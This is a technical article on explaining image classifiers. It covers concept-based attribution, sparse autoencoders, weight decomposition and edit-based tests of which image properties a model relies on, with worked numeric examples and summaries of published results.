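A network that compares two corners of an image has to compute the comparison in some layer, where the result may be a single number. Suppose a hidden unit holds the product h = x₁x₂ and the output is h. The output is then purely an interaction between the pixels x₁ and x₂, but it is additive in the hidden units, with h as the only term. A network can represent blur, overall brightness and symmetry as single numbers in the same way, even though symmetry is not a property of any individual pixel.

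Concept methods look for such numbers. Let a be the activation vector at some layer and g the rest of the network, so that f(x) = g(a). A single unit often responds to several unrelated properties, so the methods usually approximate the whole vector as a weighted sum of directions:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + … + z_Kd_K

Here zₖ is the amount of concept k that the layer registers in the image. A simple attribution score multiplies that amount by the slope of the output in the concept's direction:

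scoreₖ = zₖ · (dₖ · ∂g/∂a)

This is gradient times input applied to concepts. A wave's coefficient is always a weighted sum of pixels, but zₖ can be any function of the pixels that the earlier layers can compute.

### Three concepts in four units

Suppose a layer has four units with activations (5, 1, 2, 0.5), and the score for "dog" is

g(a) = 0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 0.3a₃ + 0.4a₄ = 2.2

Suppose also that we know three directions in this layer:

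| Concept | Direction | Amount | Slope of the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Blur | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Symmetry | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | – | – | 0.2 |

The scores sum to 2.2. Attribution to single units would give the first unit 2.5, but fur contributes 3 and blur contributes 2 to that unit's activation of 5, so its score doesn't separate the two.

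Removing the blur changes the activations to (3, 3, 2, 0.5) and the output to 1.4. The drop of 0.8 equals the score for blur because g is linear here. If the network also subtracted 1.6 and applied ReLU, the output would fall from 0.6 to 0, but the score for blur would still be 0.8. Concept scores, like pixel scores, can therefore misstate a feature's effect on the output when layers are non-linear.

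### TCAV: a direction from labelled examples

The methods differ mainly in how they find the directions. In TCAV, the user defines each direction with example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept's direction v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

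The sensitivity of a class score to the concept is the slope in that direction:

S(x) = v · ∂g/∂a

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive, regardless of its size. It measures sensitivity rather than attribution. In the worked example, the slope is the same for every image, so fur and blur would both have a TCAV score of 1, even if the photographs had no blur.

A linear classifier returns some direction for any set of images, even a meaningless set. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain it, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

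One test of TCAV against a known answer used four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The share of correct captions differed among the four training sets. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions measured how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. Fifty people who saw heat maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

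The captions were visible and always at the bottom of the picture, so this experiment doesn't test properties without a location. The method doesn't require a location, however. In a convolutional layer, the activation vector includes every position, so a direction can combine evidence from the whole image, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a concept may be encoded across all of it. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that "red" mattered for fire engines. But in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV missed a network's reliance on a blurred background even when the user supplied blur as a concept.

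### Concept relevance: one channel at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation treats each channel of a layer as a concept, so it needs no examples. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) runs layer-wise relevance propagation back to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels. This gives a separate heat map for each channel.

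Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by looking at the images in which it was most relevant to the output, rather than those in which it was most active.

In one test, the heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band containing a faint watermark. The channels most relevant in that band responded to written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant ones lowered the network's confidence, but it still recognised the safe. One of these channels also helped to classify whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures had similar watermarks. But it also responded to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would have removed legitimate evidence.

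Achtibat and colleagues also asked people whether a thick black border had influenced a classifier. People who saw concept maps with example images recognised the influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and with Integrated Gradients 54% and 50%. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, and people rated the concept explanations the least clear. Participants knew that the border was the suspected cue, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it.

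A channel is a convenient unit, but it may represent more than one property. In the worked example, this method would produce one map for the first unit that mixes fur and blur.

### Subspaces that matter to the output

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, let the directions run across channels. Like Vielhaben and colleagues, they insert an extra layer that leaves the output unchanged, but theirs rotates the activations inside the network. The columns of the rotation form groups U₁, …, U_K, each of which spans a subspace, meaning a set of one or more directions. The relevance of subspace k is

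Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

where c describes how the output responds to each activation. For gradient times input, c is the gradient. If Uₖ is the blur direction scaled to length 1, the two factors in the worked example are 2.83 and 0.28, and their product is again 0.8.

Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. If photographs differ greatly in brightness, it may return a direction for brightness even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Chormai and colleagues instead choose directions that maximise the average relevance, which depends on c as well as a. For a single subspace, these directions are the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ.

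They tested these directions with a version of the deletion test that removes patches (a lower score is better). On VGG-16, a single relevant direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for the first principal component and 9.28 for a random direction. The full layer scored 5.97, so the one direction contained most of the information needed to produce the heat map. The relevant direction scored better than the other single directions in all six set-ups, but worse than the full layer in four.

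A second version divides the layer into several subspaces and favours divisions in which every subspace has high relevance for some images. For "basketball", four subspaces picked out the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. On VGG-16, an undivided map scored 5.97 (lower is better), four random subspaces scored 4.07, and four subspaces chosen by this method scored 2.81, so much of the gain came from dividing the map at all.

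Concepts score well on this test when they highlight different parts of the image. Two whole-image properties, such as blur and brightness, would overlap everywhere and score poorly even if the method had separated them perfectly. The directions also describe activations at one position at a time, because Chormai and colleagues collected activations from random positions in each image. A concept for symmetry could therefore appear only if an earlier layer had already compared the two sides of the image.

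### Matrix factorisation

Another way to find directions without labels is to stack the activation vectors of many images or patches into a matrix A and factorise it:

A ≈ ZD, with no negative entries in Z or D

The rows of D are the directions, and each row of Z lists the amount of each direction in one image or patch. Schnake and colleagues describe work by Fel's group that applies this technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, to hidden activations. CRAFT is the group's best-known method.

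Because the factorisation allows no negative values, concepts can only add together, which tends to produce recognisable parts. This restriction suits layers that follow a ReLU, but it excludes concepts that lower a unit's activation. In the worked example, blur raises the first unit and lowers the second, so the factorisation could not find blur's direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Since about 2024, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which can learn far more directions than the layer has units. An encoder turns an activation vector v into amounts, and a decoder turns the amounts back into an activation vector:

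z = ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc) and v̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |zₖ|

The columns of W_dec are the directions. As in DictXAI, the second term is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts zₖ at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations. To attribute an output without altering it, one adds back the remainder v − v̂, holds it fixed, and multiplies each zₖ by the output's slope in the corresponding direction.

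Concepts can reconstruct a network's activations very accurately. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) expands each patch's 768 activations into 8,192 units and explains 99.8% of their variance on test images. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues explained more than 88% of the variance using 32,000 concepts, with only eight active per token. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and the limits on active units differ.

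High explained variance also doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured faint traces. If a compression trace accounts for 0.1% of the variance, the autoencoder could leave it out and still explain 99.9%. The sparsity penalty makes this omission more likely, as it does in DictXAI.

### Local and global units in CLIP

The concepts the autoencoder finds depend on which part of the network it reads. *CFM* (2026) notes that concepts from CLIP's pooled embedding, which summarises the whole image, have no location, so it encodes each patch token separately to obtain concepts that do. Someone looking for overall blur might reasonably prefer the pooled embedding.

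Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried to separate local from global units among those learned from patch tokens. They took two crops of the same photograph, shifted by one patch, so most patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels but different surroundings. For each unit, they measured how far its activation map moved relative to the patches. They called units with stable maps local and units with unstable maps global.

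They then removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained a new linear classifier on what remained:

| CLIP model | Local units | Global units | ImageNet accuracy | Without global units | Without local units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, larger images | 22,323 | 10,445 | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

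Global units were active mainly on the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues had found to hold information about the whole image. Accuracy rose slightly without the global units. In the third model, it rose even more without the local units, so either group alone was enough to recognise objects. Because each test used a new classifier, the table doesn't show which units CLIP itself relies on.

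In this study, a "global" unit is one whose activation easily changes location, not necessarily one that measures a property of the whole image. A unit that responded to overall brightness equally at every patch would have the same uniform map in both crops, so the test would classify it as local.

### Concepts for blur, lighting and processing traces

Some of the clearest candidates for whole-image concepts come from DINOv2's registers. Besides the lighting and motion blur mentioned earlier, Fel and colleagues found register concepts that seemed to respond to wide-angle distortion and shallow depth of field. They identified each concept by looking at the images that activated it most.

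To test the 100 concepts most useful for estimating depth, researchers altered the photographs and recorded how each concept's activation changed. They blurred small areas to suppress shadows, smoothed textures while keeping outlines, or kept only fine detail. The concepts formed three main groups, one responding to perspective lines, one to shadows, and one to transitions between fine and coarse texture, though some concepts had mixed responses. This is better evidence of what a concept represents than a set of example images, because each alteration changes one property while the scene stays the same.

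Evidence about processing traces is more limited. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes a detector trained to identify AI-generated images using named concepts. On one collection, the strongest signs of a generated image were "moire patterns" and "tiling artifacts". On another, the top concepts included "scan artifacts" and "print texture", which were more common in real photographs.

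These names come from a vocabulary that CLIP matches to the image, and a high match with "moire patterns" doesn't prove that the image contains any. The top concepts also changed when training started from a different random seed, so the study interprets recurring families of cues rather than single terms. The detector is a new classifier, so its concepts don't explain how an ordinary CLIP-based detector works.

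In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vision encoder of a deepfake detector. They report that some units clearly correlate with artifacts such as blurred face boundaries, but they used only 500 images and left labelling the units to future work. Their autoencoders also compressed each layer to an eighth of its size, which makes it harder to give every property its own unit.

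TCAV may suit these traces better, since the user can produce the examples. One could save the same photographs at two JPEG settings and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Both sets would show the same subjects, so the subjects could not influence the direction the classifier learns. Ramos and colleagues found that a linear classifier could predict the JPEG setting from CLIP's embeddings, so such a direction likely exists in CLIP.

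### Steering

A concept score predicts what will happen if the concept changes, and we can test that prediction by changing the amount of the concept inside the network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats the units it finds in CLIP and DINOv2 as hypotheses.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) connects a version of CLIP trained to have sparse features to a language model that describes images. Setting the strongest features for the correct label to zero effectively removed that object from the descriptions. Raising the features for a randomly chosen label steered the descriptions towards that label, but risked corrupting the model's output. In image generation, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows examples in which steering the units of an ordinary autoencoder tends to produce noisier pictures than steering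 those of the paper's own variant.

Control may be weak partly because autoencoders learn features that reconstruct the activations, whether or not the output depends on them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) instead decomposes the hidden units' contributions to the output, and reports that this gives greater control over image classifiers.

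The steering results mostly concern objects, such as turning "dog" into "cat". Steering also tests only the link from concept to output. If raising a "blur" concept changes the output, the later layers respond to that direction, but this doesn't show whether blurring a real photograph would move the activations along it.

### Decomposing the weights

Activations can contain concepts that the network never uses. Parameter decomposition, which researchers have developed since 2025, splits the weights instead. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

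W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one number from the activations, v · a, and writes the result in the direction u. In the worked example, a part with v = (½, −½, 0, 0) would read (5 − 1)/2 = 2, the amount of blur. If removing that part doesn't change the output, the network doesn't need it for this image.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, with each input needing as few parts as possible. Removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need must leave the output nearly unchanged. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the parts to keep that change small. This guards against treating a part as unnecessary only because another part can replace it.

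The first method of this kind, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), was slow and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), but tested it on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues used the 2026 method to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, and edited the model's predictions about emotions by changing the parts by hand. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links each part to the activation features it reads or writes, and scales to language models with eight billion parameters.

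Results on image models are more modest. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) decomposed the weights of a three-layer network that recognises house numbers with about 85% accuracy. The most important patterns looked like edge detectors and rough digits when displayed as images. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ordered weight components by how sharply the training error curves along them. This separated memorised training examples from more widely shared structure in both vision transformers and language models. Neither study isolates the weights a network uses to measure blur, symmetry or a camera trace.

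For such properties, weights could be more informative than any map of an image, as they were in the model of the eight alternating pixels. But in a deep network, most weights multiply activations rather than pixels, so we still have to work out what those activations mean.

### Who names the concepts

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their subjective understanding of the example images. Ro and colleagues note that a unit labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur.

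Whole-image properties are especially easy to misname because they correlate with the subject of the image. The images that most activate a "long lens" concept might all show birds, and most people would then name the concept "birds". Naming the concept in advance doesn't remove the problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first, probably because the example images for "CEO" showed suits.

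### Repeat runs, regions and remainders

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network can produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues made the results more reproducible by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. But agreement between runs could come partly from this restriction, so it doesn't prove that the network uses those concepts.

Some properties may not correspond to single directions. For example, a network might represent the angle θ from which light falls on a scene as (cos θ, sin θ). The projection onto any single direction is positive for only half of the angles, so an autoencoder needs several units for this one property, each covering part of the circle. Goodfire, an interpretability company, decomposed vision models' activations into subspaces instead and concluded that most concepts in these models are multidimensional.

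Fel and colleagues suggest that a concept is a region around a typical example. A token might be near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its activation would be the sum of these positions. They argue that each attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which can't lie outside the values it averages. If they are right, pushing a token far along one direction would take it out of the region the network normally uses, which might explain why strong steering corrupts the output.

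Every approximation also leaves a remainder. In the worked example, the remainder contributed 0.2 of the output, and it might be larger for a different image. For DINOv2, the 32,000 concepts left up to 12% of the variance unexplained. One can attribute part of the output to the remainder, as in the table, but a high score for the remainder shows only that the list of concepts is incomplete.

### Drawing a concept as a heat map

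Most of these methods still display each concept as a heat map, so they run into the same problem as pixel attribution. Even a correct pixel map can't show that a concept measures mean brightness, and a map of the tokens where the concept is active can highlight the wrong place, as it did for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts.

For a whole-image property such as brightness, it would be more useful to show how strongly the concept is present in the image, how it affects the output, and a row of photographs sorted by the concept's strength. The photographs might range from night scenes to snowfields, though a viewer might still name the concept "snow" instead of "brightness".

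## Changing one property of the image and measuring the response

To find out whether a concept means "snow" or "brightness", one can darken a photograph of a snowfield and see whether the concept's activation falls. The same test works on the model's output. One names a property, edits an image so that this property changes while the rest stays the same as far as possible, and runs the model on both versions. Over N images, the average effect of the edit is

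effect = (1/N) Σⱼ ( f(edited xⱼ) − f(xⱼ) )

The edit may change every pixel, but the measured response is a single number in the units of the output, so there is no need to divide the effect among pixels. Adding 0.1 to every pixel in the eight-pixel row raises the mean-brightness model's output by 0.1 and leaves the alternating model's output unchanged, although the two models had identical absolute-value heat maps.

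Effects in opposite directions can cancel when averaged across images. Suppose the output is the product of two corner values, with light as 1 and dark as −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Switching one corner raises the output by 2 in half of the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, although the output depends on that corner in every image. Averaging the absolute changes gives 2.

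Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measures the absolute change in the output. Because almost any edit moves the output a little, Alavi compares this change with the change from null edits, which are known to be irrelevant. One experiment planted four shortcuts in small photographs of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a border, a colour tint and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The heat-map tests needed cues with a boundary, but this method can switch a tint on and off as easily as a corner patch.

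For a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that ranking edits by their average absolute effect also ranks the shortcuts by how much the model relies on them. If a shortcut agrees with the label with probability ρ and the edit sets it at random, the average change in the log-odds is

ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

or 2.9 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time and 1.4 for one that is right 80% of the time. How faint the shortcut looks makes no difference, because training gives a faint signal a larger weight. (It does matter in a second version of the model, where the training data contain no exceptions.)

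Recording changes in the score is better than recording changes in the predicted label, because two shortcuts can together affect the prediction more than the animal does, even when changing either one alone leaves the label the same. Alavi observed this in the networks trained on cats and dogs.

### Moving a generator's trace into another image

Researchers can also take a property from one image and add it to another. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small convolutional network to identify which of 25 generators made an image. The network classifies 64-by-64-pixel squares separately, averages the results, and is right 98.9% of the time.

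Filtering gave a first indication of what the network used. When Livne and colleagues discarded the lower half of the frequency range, accuracy fell to 46.1%. When they discarded the upper half, it fell to 13.8%, where guessing would give 4%. But a filtered picture is unlike anything in the training data, so they also built new images from two sources:

new image = low frequencies of the host + α · high frequencies of the donor

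The donor was a generated image. The host was a real photograph, a picture from another generator or a flat grey field. The split between low and high frequencies was at 0.25 cycles per pixel, so the donor supplied mainly patterns that repeat every four pixels or less.

As α increased, the network increasingly classified the image as coming from the donor's generator, regardless of the kind of host. The effect weakened but persisted when Livne and colleagues cut the donor's part into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling destroys any arrangement larger than a block, so most of the evidence must lie in the fine texture rather than in its position.

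Livne and colleagues call the cue "spatially local", and one small patch is enough to compute it. A single square covering 1/256 of a picture 1,024 pixels wide was enough to get the right answer 91.9% of the time. But the texture recurs all over the picture, as traces of JPEG compression do, so it has no particular location.

Shuffling 8-pixel blocks of complete pictures reduced accuracy to nearly chance, which seems to conflict with the transplant result. The results probably differ because shuffling a complete picture puts light blocks next to dark ones and creates strong false edges, while the transplant leaves the host's smooth part intact.

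The network has no category for real photographs, so it assigns even a grey field to some generator. A changed classification therefore means little by itself. In one example with a weak transplant, the network chose a third generator that had supplied neither part. The results are convincing because the classification changed to the particular donor across different hosts.

The finding also applies only to the network tested. A second network, trained on compressed, blurred and resized copies as well as clean images, was 83.3% accurate with the upper half of the frequencies removed but only 27.6% accurate with the lower half removed. The pictures contained the same traces, but this network had learned to use the coarser ones.

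### Removing shape, texture or colour

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

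Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this experiment. The "texture" also contained colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Testing a network with conflicting cues also doesn't show how much it needs either one. Suppose a cat's shape adds 1 to the score for "cat", its texture adds 2, and other animals work the same way. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture then scores 2 for "elephant" and 1 for "cat", so the network classifies it as an elephant. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still wins by 1 to 0, so the network doesn't need texture to classify a normal photograph correctly.

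Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

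| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. Better training reduced that dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP came closest to people. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

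However, the edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the networks' performance more. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that the shuffle adds straight edges between the pieces. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, and BagNets recognise most objects from patches 33 pixels wide, so those edges may have caused part of the fall to 27.6%.

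Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both experiments and test each cue in separate images. They note that a network recognising 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one recognising 80% and 20%. With their images and a score based on how highly the network ranks the right class, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. The 2019 images gave 0.77. Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture, so the balance depends partly on that choice. But the two newer studies agree that the strong texture bias came largely from the test images.

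### Generated counterfactuals

Simple filters can't make a cat's pupils larger or a leaf look healthy. For such changes, researchers use image generators to make counterfactuals, which are versions of an image that differ in some respect and get a different output from the classifier.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced an early method, StylEx, partly because heat maps can't show properties such as size and colour. A generator learns to rebuild photographs from lists of numbers while preserving the classifier's output. A search then changes one number at a time in many images and keeps the number with the largest average effect on that output. It sets aside the images that this change explains and repeats the search on the rest.

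Changing up to ten of these numbers reversed the classification of 25% of cat and dog pictures, 67% of wild cats, 83% to 94% of faces and leaves, and all the retinal photographs. People shown two examples of a change picked out a third example 92% to 98% of the time, so the changes were mostly consistent and recognisable.

This method can only test properties that the generator has learned to reproduce. When the researchers trained the generator without the classifier, the share of retinal photographs whose classification was reversed fell from 100% to zero, because the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas.

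Doctors have since used counterfactuals to audit medical classifiers. To examine classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues generated altered skin images and had dermatologists interpret the differences. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that one classifier wrongly associated hairy skin with melanoma. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes applying StylEx to networks that classify eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts race.

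More recent methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones and found clinically meaningful information in them. That makes the images usable, but a generated image can look real and still differ from the original in several properties.

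*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered images of colorectal tumours to make a genetic feature, microsatellite instability, look more or less likely, then tested whether the changes also affected other classifiers. Most images reached the target class after small changes, and the outputs of three other classifiers moved in the intended direction. The changes therefore did not merely exploit a quirk of one network. But all three classifiers learned from the same collection of tumour images, so they could rely on the same shortcut.

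*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses existing generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 instead of training a new one for every task. Its test cases include a tissue classifier whose malignant samples all came from one hospital and benign samples from another. This case is demanding because a hospital's staining and scanner can affect the whole image.

Some generated edits isolate properties that have no specific location in the image. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes one channel of a generator at a time. For a car detector, the changes that influenced the output despite being irrelevant to the task included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. For two eyeglasses classifiers, many such changes were linked to texture and lighting. Both classifiers had high test accuracy, but irrelevant changes affected 113 images for one and 86 for the other.

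### Agents that propose and test properties

In all these methods, a person has to name the property, either before the edit or after seeing it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to name it instead.

The agent looks at the images with the highest scores, suggests properties that might explain those scores, generates or edits images to test each suggestion, and settles on a description. It then makes new images with and without the property. If the model's scores don't separate the two groups well enough, the agent revises its description and starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

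Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that checked for an attribute and lowered the score when it was absent. One model gave birds a full score only on a beach. To measure accuracy, they generated ten images that should score high according to the agent's description and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as predicted. Accuracy rose over the rounds and exceeded that of three methods without the self-check. A language model that compared the descriptions with the true dependencies chose the agent's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

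Pairs of attributes were harder. The agent found both attributes in four of five models that required the two together, such as one that detected a bench only if it was wooden and on a beach. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five models. It found neither in three of those five, which doesn't fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that the agent stops once it has found one. It may have failed because either attribute can replace the other, as with the maximum of two pixels.

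The agent also examined working models. It concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In real photographs, the average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. The average teacher score was only slightly higher with a classroom (0.25) than without (0.23). These comparisons used different photographs rather than edited versions of the same ones, so the pedestrians near crosswalks may also have been easier to see.

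The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so current agents can probably do better. But the planted attributes were things like colour, material, setting and the age of the people shown, and none was overall brightness, blur or a compression trace. Such properties are hard to request from an image generator in words, although an agent that writes code, as this one does, could darken or recompress a photograph directly.

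Researchers have to think of a property before they can test it. Alavi's automatic version looks for candidates by comparing captions of images the model gets wrong with captions of images it confidently gets right. A caption may mention a beach, but it is unlikely to mention the camera's sensor. The frequency transplant worked because Livne and colleagues already suspected fine texture. Gichoya and colleagues similarly had to decide which frequencies to filter out of X-rays.

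### What else an edit changes

A simple edit can change more than the property it targets. Suppose half of a photograph has brightness 0.2 and the other half 0.6. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.6, but also raises the difference between the halves from 0.4 to 0.6. Adding 0.2 to every pixel also raises the mean to 0.6 but leaves the difference at 0.4. A network that measures contrast would respond to the first edit and not to the second, so comparing the responses to both edits helps separate the effect of brightness from that of contrast.

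Automatic edits can also damage the subject. Suppose a classifier ignores the background, but 5% of the edits meant to replace the background also erase the dog and lower the output by 0.8. The average effect is then −0.04, which could be mistaken for a weak dependence on the background. Alavi has a model check every edit, then has people check a random sample of the accepted edits to put an upper limit on the share that are bad.

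Bad edits do more harm if developers then retrain the network on them to remove a shortcut. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group to zero. On real benchmarks, retraining on fully generated edits worked better than ordinary training in five of six cases, but worse than retraining on exact edits. The generated edits repaint a selected region, which suits a watermark better than a tint over the whole image.

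Image generators also have biases. Li and colleagues' generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, which makes it harder to discover that a tie detector depends on the wearer being a man. When the researchers varied this bias, the agent still found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

A hidden trace is harder to notice. If a small network can tell 25 generators apart, a classifier could react to the generator's texture instead of the property the edit was meant to change. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) checked for this after finding a bias linked to the typical colours of objects in pictures made with DALL-E 3. It used the same process to make pictures of objects in unnatural colours, and the bias disappeared. A trace common to all the pictures would still have been there, so it can't explain the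 bias.

For edited photographs, one can run the original through the generator without changing anything and use the result for comparison. If z describes the original and z′ differs only in the chosen property, the effect is

f(G(z′)) − f(G(z))

where G is the generator. Any trace that G leaves equally in both images is then the same on each side of the comparison. A trace that varies with the property itself would remain, and only a different kind of edit, such as a filter or a second photograph, could reveal it.
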